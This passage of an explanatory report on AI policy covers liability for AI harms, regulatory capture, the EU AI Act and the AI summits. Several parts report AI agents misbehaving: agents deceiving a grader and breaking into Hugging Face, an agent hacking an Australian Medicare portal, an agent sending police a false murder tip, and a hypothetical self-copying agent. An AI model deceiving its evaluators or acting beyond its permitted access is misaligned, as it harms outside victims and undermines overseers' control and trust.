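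Swoboda and his colleagues defend the British summit's emphasis. They argue that international meetings deal with global problems, just as climate summits put global warming ahead of habitat loss. This is a reasonable case for discussing extinction, but it does not explain why the summit left out data work. The contracts that connected OpenAI to data workers in Nairobi spanned at least two countries' legal systems, and no single government could regulate the whole chain. If international scope is the test, data workers' pay belongs on the agenda too.

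The definition of "safety" may matter more than the programme of any one meeting. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) contrasts a field that tries to prevent any harm from AI with one that considers only catastrophic harm from future systems. Under the narrower definition, governments would not consult experts in present harms, and researchers who studied existing systems would have to show that their work reduced the risk of a future catastrophe. Developers could also talk about safety while resisting effective rules. For example, if a safety institute advertises only for staff with experience in cybersecurity and biology, an expert in employment discrimination will not apply, and the institute's advice will omit her subject even if nobody decided to exclude it.

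Concern about catastrophe could plausibly crowd out work on present harms. Britain's AI Security Institute may be an example, since it has moved from ethical concerns towards cyberwarfare and catastrophic risk. But this counts as crowding out only if the work on ethics shrank because the work on catastrophe grew. Ministers may instead have cared less about ethics for unrelated reasons, or expected other regulators to deal with it.

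### Are the warnings a form of advertising?

Some critics think the distraction is deliberate. Gebru has called talk of extinction a diversion by the same people who put large sums into AI companies. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, develop the accusation using the sociological idea of a moral panic. In a typical moral panic, politicians and the press exaggerate the danger posed by a marginal group and turn public anger on it. Luccioni and LaCroix think the panic over AI is inverted, because it comes mainly from the executives and investors who sell the technology. In their view, claiming that a product could destroy civilisation makes it sound immensely powerful, which attracts investors, and leaves the public arguing about an imaginary machine instead of water, electricity and wages.

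They apply this to the break-in at Hugging Face, where they think talk of "rogue" agents made OpenAI's security failures look like unpredictable software behaviour. The warning about language is fair, but METR's investigation found both poor security and agents that had worked together to deceive a grader.

Their account of who spreads the alarm is less convincing. It leaves out Hinton and Bengio, and it does not fit Sanders, who wants to ban the product. Not all executives raise the alarm, either. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of speculative predictions about what AI would do. But Meta was also selling AI, so if a company's interests make its warnings suspect, they also cast doubt on Meta's reassurances and its support for the distraction hypothesis.

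It is also unclear whether the advertising works. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports that the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei's warnings for making the public dislike AI. Baker worried that this hostility, which had fed opposition to data centres, was making business difficult. Amodei blamed a lack of trust instead, and said the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised. Warnings could still impress investors while alienating people who live near data centres. But according to Kahn, strong demand for coding tools partly explains Anthropic's rapid growth, and customers can judge those tools without believing that AI could be catastrophic.

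A warning can be true even when the people giving it profit from it. Companies that make smoke alarms, for example, profit from fear of fire, which is a real danger. The profit motive is a reason to look for evidence from people with nothing to sell. Such evidence is available for some AI risks and scarce for others.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. The Nation compares Sacks with Seymour, the socialist writer who calls warnings of catastrophe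 a sales pitch. The essay agrees that exaggerating the threat can serve companies, but it does not dismiss the researchers' fears as fearmongering.

Sacks and the critics on the left want opposite things. He fears a government agency that would make developers wait for approval of their AI models and put the United States at a disadvantage to China. Luccioni and LaCroix want governments to hold companies accountable and make better use of existing regulation. They think licensing, computing thresholds and expensive paperwork may favour large laboratories over small developers and open-source projects, depending on how legislators design the rules.

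Suppose a safety plan costs $2 million a year to write and maintain, whatever the size of the company. That is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $1 billion, but 20 per cent for one that earns $10 million. The large company might welcome a rule that requires one, because it can easily afford it and its small rival cannot.

Anthropic's main reply is that the laws it supports exempt smaller rivals. According to The Decoder, Amodei pointed out that California's SB 53 affects only companies with revenue above $500 million. He told KQED, for *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, that the company did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of" it. In August 2026 he added that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic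 of "regulatory capture"* reports that co-founder Jack Clark had found Sacks's attack "perplexing" because Anthropic agreed with the administration on so much.

Most other established AI companies did not act as if SB 53 would benefit them, which supports this reply. Anthropic was the only major AI company to back the bill openly, and The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI used legal threats to pressure its supporters.

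An exemption solves only compliance costs. A large company may also influence what the rules require. Amodei had mixed feelings about California's earlier bill because its precise tests seemed too rigid for a fast-moving field, and he preferred the later one. He may have been right about the tests, but his company was still helping to obtain looser rules for itself. Under licensing, a growing company that reached the frontier would also need permission to compete with the companies already there.

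Kahn replies to Sacks with Stuart Russell's quip that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to comply with more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. California's law has made this less true, but Kahn thinks it still holds at the federal level. Large chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, yet the city has more than 3,000 restaurants. Opening a restaurant costs much less than starting a frontier laboratory, so the comparison shows only that regulation and competition can coexist.

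Rules on present harms also favour large companies. A duty to document every source of training data or audit every hiring tool would cost a small firm proportionally more. Legislators would also find it harder to exempt small firms from these rules than from frontier rules, because a tiny company's hiring tool can reject as many women as a large company's. If favouring large companies counts against frontier rules, it also counts against disclosure and audit rules.

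### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Records of government action would be more useful than further opinion surveys. Researchers could count hearings, bills, specialist staff and enforcement cases for each kind of harm, before and after events such as the extinction statement or the Hugging Face break-in.

Whether concern about catastrophe seems to crowd out present harms can depend on what researchers count. Suppose that a legislature holds 20 hearings on AI in one year, 12 of them about present harms. After a famous scientist warns of extinction, it holds 40, of which 16 are about present harms. Their share has fallen from 60 to 40 per cent, but their number has risen by a third, so each side could quote the figure it preferred. To judge the warning's effect, researchers would need to estimate how many hearings on present harms there would have been without it. If the number rose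 from 12 to 20 in similar legislatures that paid the warning little attention, the warning probably crowded some out, but if it stayed at 12 there, the warning probably led to more of them.

Meeting minutes and budgets could provide more direct evidence of crowding out, for example if officials had dropped an inquiry into hiring software to staff one on loss of control over AI. They would also show whether the staff came from discrimination work or from something unrelated to AI.

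Researchers could test for capture by comparing what companies ask for in public with what they request in private meetings, tracking whose amendments reach the final text, and checking whether fewer new companies enter the market after a rule takes effect. An economist could test the advertising claim by checking whether a listed AI company's share price rises when its executives warn of disaster, excluding days when they also announce a new model.

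## Who answers for what an AI system does?

In the reply DAIR published in 2023, Gebru, Bender and their co-authors wrote that accountability "properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". They feared that exaggerated talk about AI would lead people to imagine a mind behind a program's output, and then to attribute people's decisions to the program. A program cannot compensate a victim or lose a job, so a victim who accepts that "the AI did it" has nobody to sue. The four also denied that the race to build larger systems was preordained, describing it as a set of decisions driven by the profit motive.

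### The accountability sink

The writer Dan Davies uses "accountability sink" for an arrangement that lets people pass blame along until nobody is held responsible. For example, a clerk tells a woman that the computer has refused her benefits, the clerk's manager says that a contractor wrote the software, and the contractor says that it followed the ministry's rules. An essay in The Contrarian, an American political publication, calls superintelligent AI the ultimate accountability sink, because people who discuss what AI might decide to do spend less time on what its makers are choosing to do now. Like Luccioni and LaCroix, the essay argues that talk of "rogue" agents drew attention away from OpenAI's own failures in the Hugging Face break-in.

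The pursuit of superintelligence can also be an excuse for carelessness. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, compares OpenAI's hacking test to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway, hoping that one will finish without crashing. He calls this negligent. He thinks the company probably justified it as a step towards "summoning a digital God", but adds that it may also have wanted a good score before selling shares.

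Those are real dangers, but after the break-in most people in power blamed the company. The Blaze's *Bessent blames Sam Altman for OpenAI's rogue tech* (2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying "it is humans who are responsible, not the AI". The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?*, reprinted from the New York Times, reports that Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang, David Sacks and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, agree that AI companies are liable.

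An official can name the right company, though, and still choose a bad legal test, which could protect the company more than any talk of rogue agents. One Australian official told the New York Times that liability has to be traced back to "the intent of a person or a company". As far as anyone knows, nobody at OpenAI intended the agents to attack other organisations, so a test based on intent might find no one liable.

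### Where people who fear catastrophe agree

People who fear superintelligence mostly hold companies responsible too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom The Contrarian calls the ultimate AI doomer, co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, an answer headed *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* describes corporate cultures that encourage "the clever cutting of corners" and does not exempt AI companies. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) wants humanity to "close the gates" to superintelligence, which makes sense only if building it is a choice. Representative Greg Casar, whose bill would ban superintelligence, thinks companies would invest more in safety if they understood that "their products have to be safe before they can advance". Talking Points Memo quotes him with approval, although it considers predictions of extinction a big distraction.

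The two camps disagree about whether an AI system can act on its own, but the law can hold a company responsible without settling that question. Under strict liability, a person or company must pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places is responsible for anyone the tiger hurts, whatever precautions he took. The owner is liable even though the tiger acts on its own. Someone who thinks AI agents have goals and someone who thinks they only predict text could therefore support the same rule. They are more likely to disagree about whether a company should need a licence before it can operate an AI system.

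### Who can prevent which harm

Several companies usually handle an AI product before it affects anyone, and each controls something the others do not. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, deployers, users and "inference providers", which host and run models, to secure the systems they control. The table also includes suppliers of training data.

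| Party | What it controls | Harm it is well placed to prevent | What it usually cannot control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Which records, texts and pictures it passes on | Bias from one-sided hiring records | What the finished model is used for |
| Developer | Training, safeguards and the security of tests | An agent's escape during a test | How each customer uses the results |
| Inference provider | The computers on which a model runs | Continued attacks by a customer's agent | Flaws in the model itself |
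| Deployer | The purpose of the system and the checks by staff | Unfair rejections of job applicants | How the developer trained the model |
| User | Instructions and permissions | Deliberate misuse, or needless access to a bank account | Hidden defects |

Often more than one party could have prevented the harm. If only the developer of a hiring tool biased against women were liable, the recruitment agency using it would have little reason to compare how many men and women it interviewed, and if only the agency were liable, the developer could go on selling the tool to others. Ideally the rejected women could claim full compensation from either company, and the companies would then divide the cost between them, since applicants cannot know what each company did.

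Companies can also use contracts to push costs onto customers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves the customer to bear an AI agent's losses. The customer can limit how much the agent may spend, but is the person least able to find a fault in the model.

Blame for the Hugging Face break-in was fairly easy to assign, because OpenAI had developed the agents, run them and given them their task. It is harder to assign when a developer has released a model openly and several other people have changed it. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that speakers at a Congressional Internet Caucus event in October raised this problem, along with cases in which a user deliberately tells an agent to break the law.

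Holding someone responsible would be harder still if an agent had no owner. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, imagines an agent called Lucy that controls its own cryptocurrency, rents a server and copies itself there. Nobody has documented such an agent, but Lopez thinks current technology would allow one. A new project, the Agent Name Service, aims to let people trace an agent to whoever launched it, much as existing records help them find out who runs a website. This would help with registered agents, but Lucy would presumably not be registered.

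*Weighing the Risks*, a 2023 essay in Just Security, suggested dividing the work by type of risk. Governments would lead on bias and exploited labour, while AI companies and researchers, with public funding and some regulation, would do most to prevent loss of control. This division matches who has the technical knowledge. But OpenAI's staff knew more than anyone else about the July test and still failed to secure it, so even the company best able to prevent a harm may need someone else to make it do so.

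### Why a duty to pay afterwards is not enough

Governments can make companies take precautions before harm occurs or make them pay for it afterwards. Requiring a licence or a test beforehand can prevent an irreversible loss, but officials have to guess what might go wrong. Liability takes less foresight from legislators, because the company usually knows its own system best and the prospect of paying damages gives it a reason to find the cheapest effective precaution.

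That incentive weakens when the possible damage exceeds what the company could pay. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a test with a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage:

- The expected harm is 1 per cent of $1 trillion, or $10 billion.
- The company can lose at most the $100 billion it is worth.
- Its expected liability is therefore at most 1 per cent of $100 billion, or $1 billion.

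Suppose that a safer test environment would cost $3 billion and eliminate the risk. It would prevent $10 billion of expected harm, so it is worth building. But it would save the company only $1 billion in expected liability, so a company that considered only its liability would not build it. A regulator could forbid the test until the company had built the safer environment.

If the worst possible damage were $50 billion, the company could pay all of it, and its expected liability would equal the expected harm. The problem therefore arises only with very large disasters. The most the company could pay may also be less than $100 billion, because an AI company's market value depends largely on expected future profits, and investors would no longer expect those profits after a trillion-dollar disaster. Strict liability would not close the gap, because it makes a company more likely to have to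 pay without giving it any more money.

With present harms, companies can escape liability for the opposite reason, that each harm is small and hard to discover. Suppose a hiring tool costs 1,000 women $5,000 each in lost wages, or $5 million in total. If only one in 50 finds out and wins her case, the company pays $100,000, which is 2 per cent of the damage, compared with the 10 per cent faced by the company in the first example. Audits and disclosure would help more of the women discover that they have a claim, whereas victims of a trillion-dollar disaster would know about the harm but could not collect.

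Compulsory insurance might narrow the gap for large disasters. The panel in October discussed a scheme based on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents. If a company had to insure itself for $500 billion, an insurer that believed in the 1 per cent risk would charge at least $5 billion, and the company could reduce that bill by making its tests safer. But insurers would have to estimate a probability that nobody can measure, and they might refuse to offer so much cover. The Price-Anderson Act also limits how much the nuclear industry has to pay, so an AI version might become the "liability shield" that Bessent accused the AI industry of seeking.

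Executives can be threatened with prison even if their company could never pay for the damage. Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* proposes prosecuting executives whose systems break into other people's computers. The main federal hacking law covers intentional or knowing access, which prosecutors would struggle to prove if nobody expected the attack. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the New York Times that this could lead to "victims without perpetrators". Some criminal laws require only recklessness, and an executive who had ignored clear warnings might be guilty under those.

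Support for strict liability has grown since the summer. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that American courts could apply an existing doctrine on ultrahazardous activities, which remain dangerous however carefully people carry them out. The traditional example is blasting with explosives. Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, could discourage open-source development, and might push AI companies into competing with their own customers. His concern about open source is reasonable, because a developer cannot supervise people who download its model. Competition with customers is also plausible, since a company that had to pay for its customers' mistakes might prefer to run their services itself.

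### European product liability

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is the broadest new law on compensation for harm from AI. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products put on the market after that date. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the directive treats software as a product, even when customers use it over the internet, and AI providers as manufacturers. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but she does not have to prove that anyone was careless.

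Someone who cannot see inside an AI model could still find it very difficult to prove a defect. Courts can therefore order a company to disclose evidence once the claimant shows that her case is plausible. If the company refuses, the court may presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm, as Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes, so someone whom a chatbot drove into severe depression could have a claim.

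The directive would be much less useful in the other cases in this dispute. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, but a woman rejected by a hiring tool has suffered none of these. Only people can claim, so Hugging Face could not. OpenAI's agents were also running in an internal test and were not on the market. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, according to ActuIA, so a person whose agent wastes her savings would get nothing either.

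Progress in the member states has been uneven. In late October, The Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) described Germany as well advanced and Spain as at an early stage. By 4 December, Ireland had not published a draft law, although Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the responsible department expected to meet the deadline. The old rules will continue to cover older products for about ten years. Britain is further behind. Its Law Commission, which advises on law reform, has proposed treating software as a product but will not publish its final report until late 2027.

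A second European law could have filled some of the gaps. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier to prove claims, including discrimination claims, against people or companies at fault. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in October 2026 in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its revival. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants a new act to cover testing and development as well. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the AI Act mostly sets rules for companies, and someone who has lost a job or a child because of an AI system will also want to know who will compensate them.

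According to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*, an Italian decree in force since 30 September lets anyone harmed by an AI system ask for evidence, benefit from a presumption that the system caused the harm, and claim directly from the company's insurer. The decree also makes it a crime to omit compulsory safeguards from a high-risk system if this endangers life or public safety. Prosecutors may have few chances to use this offence before December 2027, because the EU has postponed most duties for such systems until then or later.

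### American courts

Under California's AB 316, a company or person who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a civil claim by arguing that the system acted autonomously. This puts DAIR's principle into law, though defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it.

Calo points out that negligence is hard to prove when a model does something harmful for the first time. That argument was easier to make before July 2026. AI companies have now disclosed dozens of break-ins, so a developer that connects a badly secured test to the internet will find it hard to claim surprise. Past incidents can therefore help to prove negligence in later cases, even when nobody wins compensation for the incidents themselves.

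The best-known lawsuit over hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley says that employers who used Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and he sued Workday rather than the employers. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, but they allow a rejected applicant to sue the company that knows how the software ranks applicants.

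Families have sued Character.AI and OpenAI over the deaths of teenagers who had used their chatbots. The companies replied that the US Constitution protects chatbot output as free speech, or that a 1996 law shields websites from liability for what users post. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to treat the output of Character.AI's models as protected speech. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several others, so no jury has decided whether the chatbot caused the teenager's death. It is still unclear whether the 1996 law protects AI companies.

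Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy by mid-October, according to Kahn's newsletter. People with unpaid claims against a bankrupt company usually have to share what is left with its other creditors. A small company can run out of money long before it causes a trillion dollars of damage, so the limits of liability also affect victims of present harms.

### Who answered for the incidents of 2026

Australia held the most public inquiry. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from nearly 100 pages of official messages. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed an address that the agency running Medicare uses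 for tips from the public. Staff read the email the next day, but the prime minister's office did not learn of the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend the parliamentary hearing on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it. Liability law can do little without a duty to report if victims depend on the company responsible to tell them they were harmed.

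The pressure changed OpenAI's behaviour. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon told the committee that the company had reported another hack, in New South Wales, within 48 hours. OpenAI has also informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents, and says it would support compulsory reporting. The Australian government is considering requiring it and is examining whether the hack broke the law. It may propose AI safety legislation in 2027.

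In October, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency is looking for possible breaches of consumer protection law. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that it also plans to question senior executives under oath. The FTC can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and has done so when companies failed to protect customers' data. This power is better suited to cases where a company misled its own customers than to cases where its AI agents attacked someone else, though the FTC's chairman has suggested that developers should be liable for hacks that result from their tests.

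Anthropic revealed that one of its agents had filled in visa applications and sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a murder. The company did not tell the governments involved until months after the events. The White House then went beyond its usual voluntary agreements and ordered frontier companies to disclose known incidents at once and help repair the damage. Kahn calls this the closest the administration had come to imposing a requirement on the companies.

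Florida's attorney general asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models until an outside group had approved its safety measures. A non-profit sued over the Hugging Face attack in September, and California's attorney general sued over it on 16 November. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* mentions a suit against OpenAI by eight other states, which relies on consumer protection law. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

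By early December 2026 no regulator or court was publicly known to have fined either company or awarded damages over the break-ins. Lawsuits take time, and any awards will probably be modest because compensation depends on harm and most of the incidents caused little. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen personal records in the Medicare portal, so Australia's measurable loss may be mostly staff time. A company can therefore owe almost nothing in court for a near miss, even one that is strong evidence of danger.

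A regulator's fine does not have to match the damage. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales, which would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in sales. The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October, after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

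Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not apply to a model that a company is still testing. A Commission official answered in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Act applies once a model escapes its test and affects the European market. If the lawyers are right, a company could avoid the Act's penalties for an accident like the one in July. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

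## How the European Union, Britain and the summits have weighed the two aims

The AI Act is the most developed example of the combined approach. It covers both hiring software and frontier models, through two sets of duties with different dates and enforcers. In 2026 the EU postponed one set and kept the other on schedule. The European Commission plans to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic under the Act.

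### Two tracks in one law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and designed it around how AI is used. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring and most software that infers workers' emotions. It places heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, education, policing, migration, justice and access to essential services, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. AI that keeps products such as medical devices safe is also high-risk. Spam filters and most other software have few duties or none.

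Under the high-risk rules, a company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants must examine its training data for bias, keep records, test the tool's accuracy and make sure a person can overrule it. A recruitment agency that uses the tool must tell applicants so and put competent staff in charge of it. The Act covers the quality of data labelling but not labellers' pay.

Legislators added the second track during the 2023 negotiations. It applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The developer must document the model, inform the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model carries "systemic risk". Its developer must also test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect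 the model from theft.

The training-data summary follows a template that the Commission issued in July 2025. A developer names the large datasets it used and describes the rest more generally. For material copied from the web, it lists the top 10 per cent of domain names by the amount of content taken (smaller companies list fewer). An illustrator might learn that a developer had copied a big picture-sharing site, but not whether her own pictures were among the copies. If she published them only on a small personal site, that site would probably not be listed.

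The Act's highest fines are for banned practices, at up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide yearly sales, whichever is larger. The maximum for breaching the high-risk or general-purpose duties is €15 million or 3 per cent, so a company faces the same maximum fine for an untested hiring tool as for an untested frontier model. The main difference is that national authorities supervise most high-risk systems, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models.

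### What the code of practice left optional

The Act only outlines the duties for general-purpose models. Independent experts filled in the details in a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary but gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

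The safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Signatories must always assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Early drafts also required them to assess large-scale discrimination. In March 2025 the drafters moved it to a list of further risks for companies to consider, and civil-rights groups objected.

This is better evidence for the distraction hypothesis than most of what its supporters cite, because discrimination, a present harm, lost its place in a document that kept the catastrophic risks. But the drafters had a legal reason. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the abilities of the most powerful models, and quite weak software can discriminate. On that reading, discrimination belongs with the high-risk duties. The EU then postponed those duties, so for now neither the systemic-risk duties nor the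 high-risk ones require anyone to test a hiring tool for bias.

### The Omnibus of 2026

In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the Act as part of a "Digital Omnibus" meant to simplify EU law. White & Case explains that legislators separated the AI amendments from the rest of the package to bring them into force before the high-risk duties took effect. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline.

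The high-risk duties for hiring and other listed uses now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products begin in August 2028 instead of August 2027. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects a woman in the meantime, she can still sue under discrimination law, but she may have little evidence because the seller need not have tested the tool. Some protection will be missing even after the duties begin, because a system already on sale by then is generally exempt until its makers change its design significantly, and a later start exempts more systems.

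Legislators also weakened a duty that already applied. Companies had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now only have to take measures that support such understanding.

Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the amendments left the duties on general-purpose AI models and the existing bans unchanged. The Commission's power to enforce the general-purpose duties began on 2 August 2026, as planned. Rules on telling people when they are dealing with a chatbot or looking at a deepfake took effect the same day, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, although AI content generators already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks.

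The Omnibus also added protection against present harms. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent or that make child sexual abuse material (AKOS, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*). According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the ban covers apps built for the purpose, and also general image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from them and the company lacks reasonable safeguards. Unlike a labelling duty, this rule makes the company try to prevent such images, which is much closer to what the harm-first writers wanted.

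Another amendment would help auditors. Checking whether a tool disadvantages an ethnic group requires knowing which applicants belong to it, but data protection law restricts the use of that information. The original Act let developers of high-risk systems use it to detect bias, under strict conditions. The Omnibus extends this permission to deployers and to makers of other AI systems, so the recruitment agency could check its own rankings without waiting for the developer.

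### Distraction, missing standards or lobbying?

In the Omnibus, the EU postponed the duties that protect rights and kept the ones that address catastrophe, which fits the distraction hypothesis. But the EU gave different reasons for the delay in the recitals: technical standards were late, many countries had not set up the authorities that would enforce the rules, and compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

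Engineers need standards because a phrase like "appropriate accuracy" does not specify what to measure. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025, but they were late, and the law firms CMS and Freshfields both cite the delay as a reason for the new dates. Developers of general-purpose models had the code of practice instead, and their rules needed only one enforcer, which already existed. The high-risk duties depended on authorities in 27 countries and applied to far more companies.

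This explains why some delay was convenient, but not why legislators chose 16 months or why they softened the duty to train staff, which needed no technical standard. Industry pressure probably explains more of those choices. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause. Two months later Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose report on competitiveness guides much of the Commission's economic policy, also urged the Commission to delay the next stage of high-risk rules.

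The companies had asked for a pause on both tracks and got it on one. If lobbying alone explained the delay, the general-purpose duties should have been delayed too. The missing standards seem to have made some duties vulnerable, and lobbying helped determine how much those duties were changed. Fear of catastrophe may have protected the general-purpose duties, but keeping one set of duties does not require postponing another, and the Commission proposed the delay eight months before the break-in at Hugging Face.

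The AI Office could become a better test of whether one aim crowds out the other. The Omnibus put it in charge of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and of AI within very large online platforms. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool based on its own model, the officials who investigate escaped agents might also have to investigate biased rankings. When a national authority asks the office to act on such a system, the office has four months to say whether it will. Its refusals, and the reasons for them, would show whether crowding out was happening. The recitals call for enough permanent expert staff but leave funding to the EU's ordinary budget negotiations.

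### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have also discussed AI at four large summits, which cannot make law but do show what the hosts thought was urgent.

| Summit | Main subjects | Who took part | What they signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Misuse and loss of control of frontier AI | About 150 officials, executives, researchers and campaigners | A declaration by 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU |
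| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | A smaller meeting, partly online | Safety promises by 16 companies; a statement by 27 countries and the EU, without China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Public-interest AI, work, innovation, trust and governance | More than 1,000 people from about 100 countries | A statement by about 60 countries, including China but not the US or Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Development, access to AI, skills and trust | Many more governments, companies and members of the public | A voluntary declaration by more than 80 countries, including the US and China |

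The Bletchley Declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but also mentioned bias, privacy and fairness. The guest list caused more anger than the text. More than 100 unions, campaign groups and experts wrote to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, saying that the summit had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. A few critics of the industry did attend, including people from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which both study AI's social effects.

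The governments of Kenya and the Philippines also attended, but a government that wants outsourcing contracts does not necessarily represent the people who label the data. Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, worry that if rich countries and their companies write the rules, poorer countries would depend on the AI powers even for how their needs are described. They want the United Nations to host the negotiations, which would include more participants, though most would still be governments.

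Companies made their most specific promises about catastrophic risk at the Seoul summit. OpenAI, Google, the Chinese firm Zhipu and others agreed to publish safety plans, to say which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Nobody could enforce these promises, but the EU's code of practice later made a similar plan one way for companies to meet a legal duty.

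The hosts of the Paris summit broadened the programme to include work and the environment, much as Bletchley's critics had wanted. Rules on labour and discrimination still did not begin to appear, which suggests that alarm about extinction had not been the obstacle to them. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, told the delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. Britain refused to sign the summit's statement, complaining that it was too vague about global governance and contained too little on national security. In New Delhi the countries again avoided binding commitments.

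As the summits' attention shifted away from catastrophic risk, most of it seems to have gone to investment and growth, and little to workers. Four meetings with different hosts are a small sample, and summits seldom produce binding rules. Still, the pattern suggests that both aims compete with investment and growth for attention.

### Britain's missing bill

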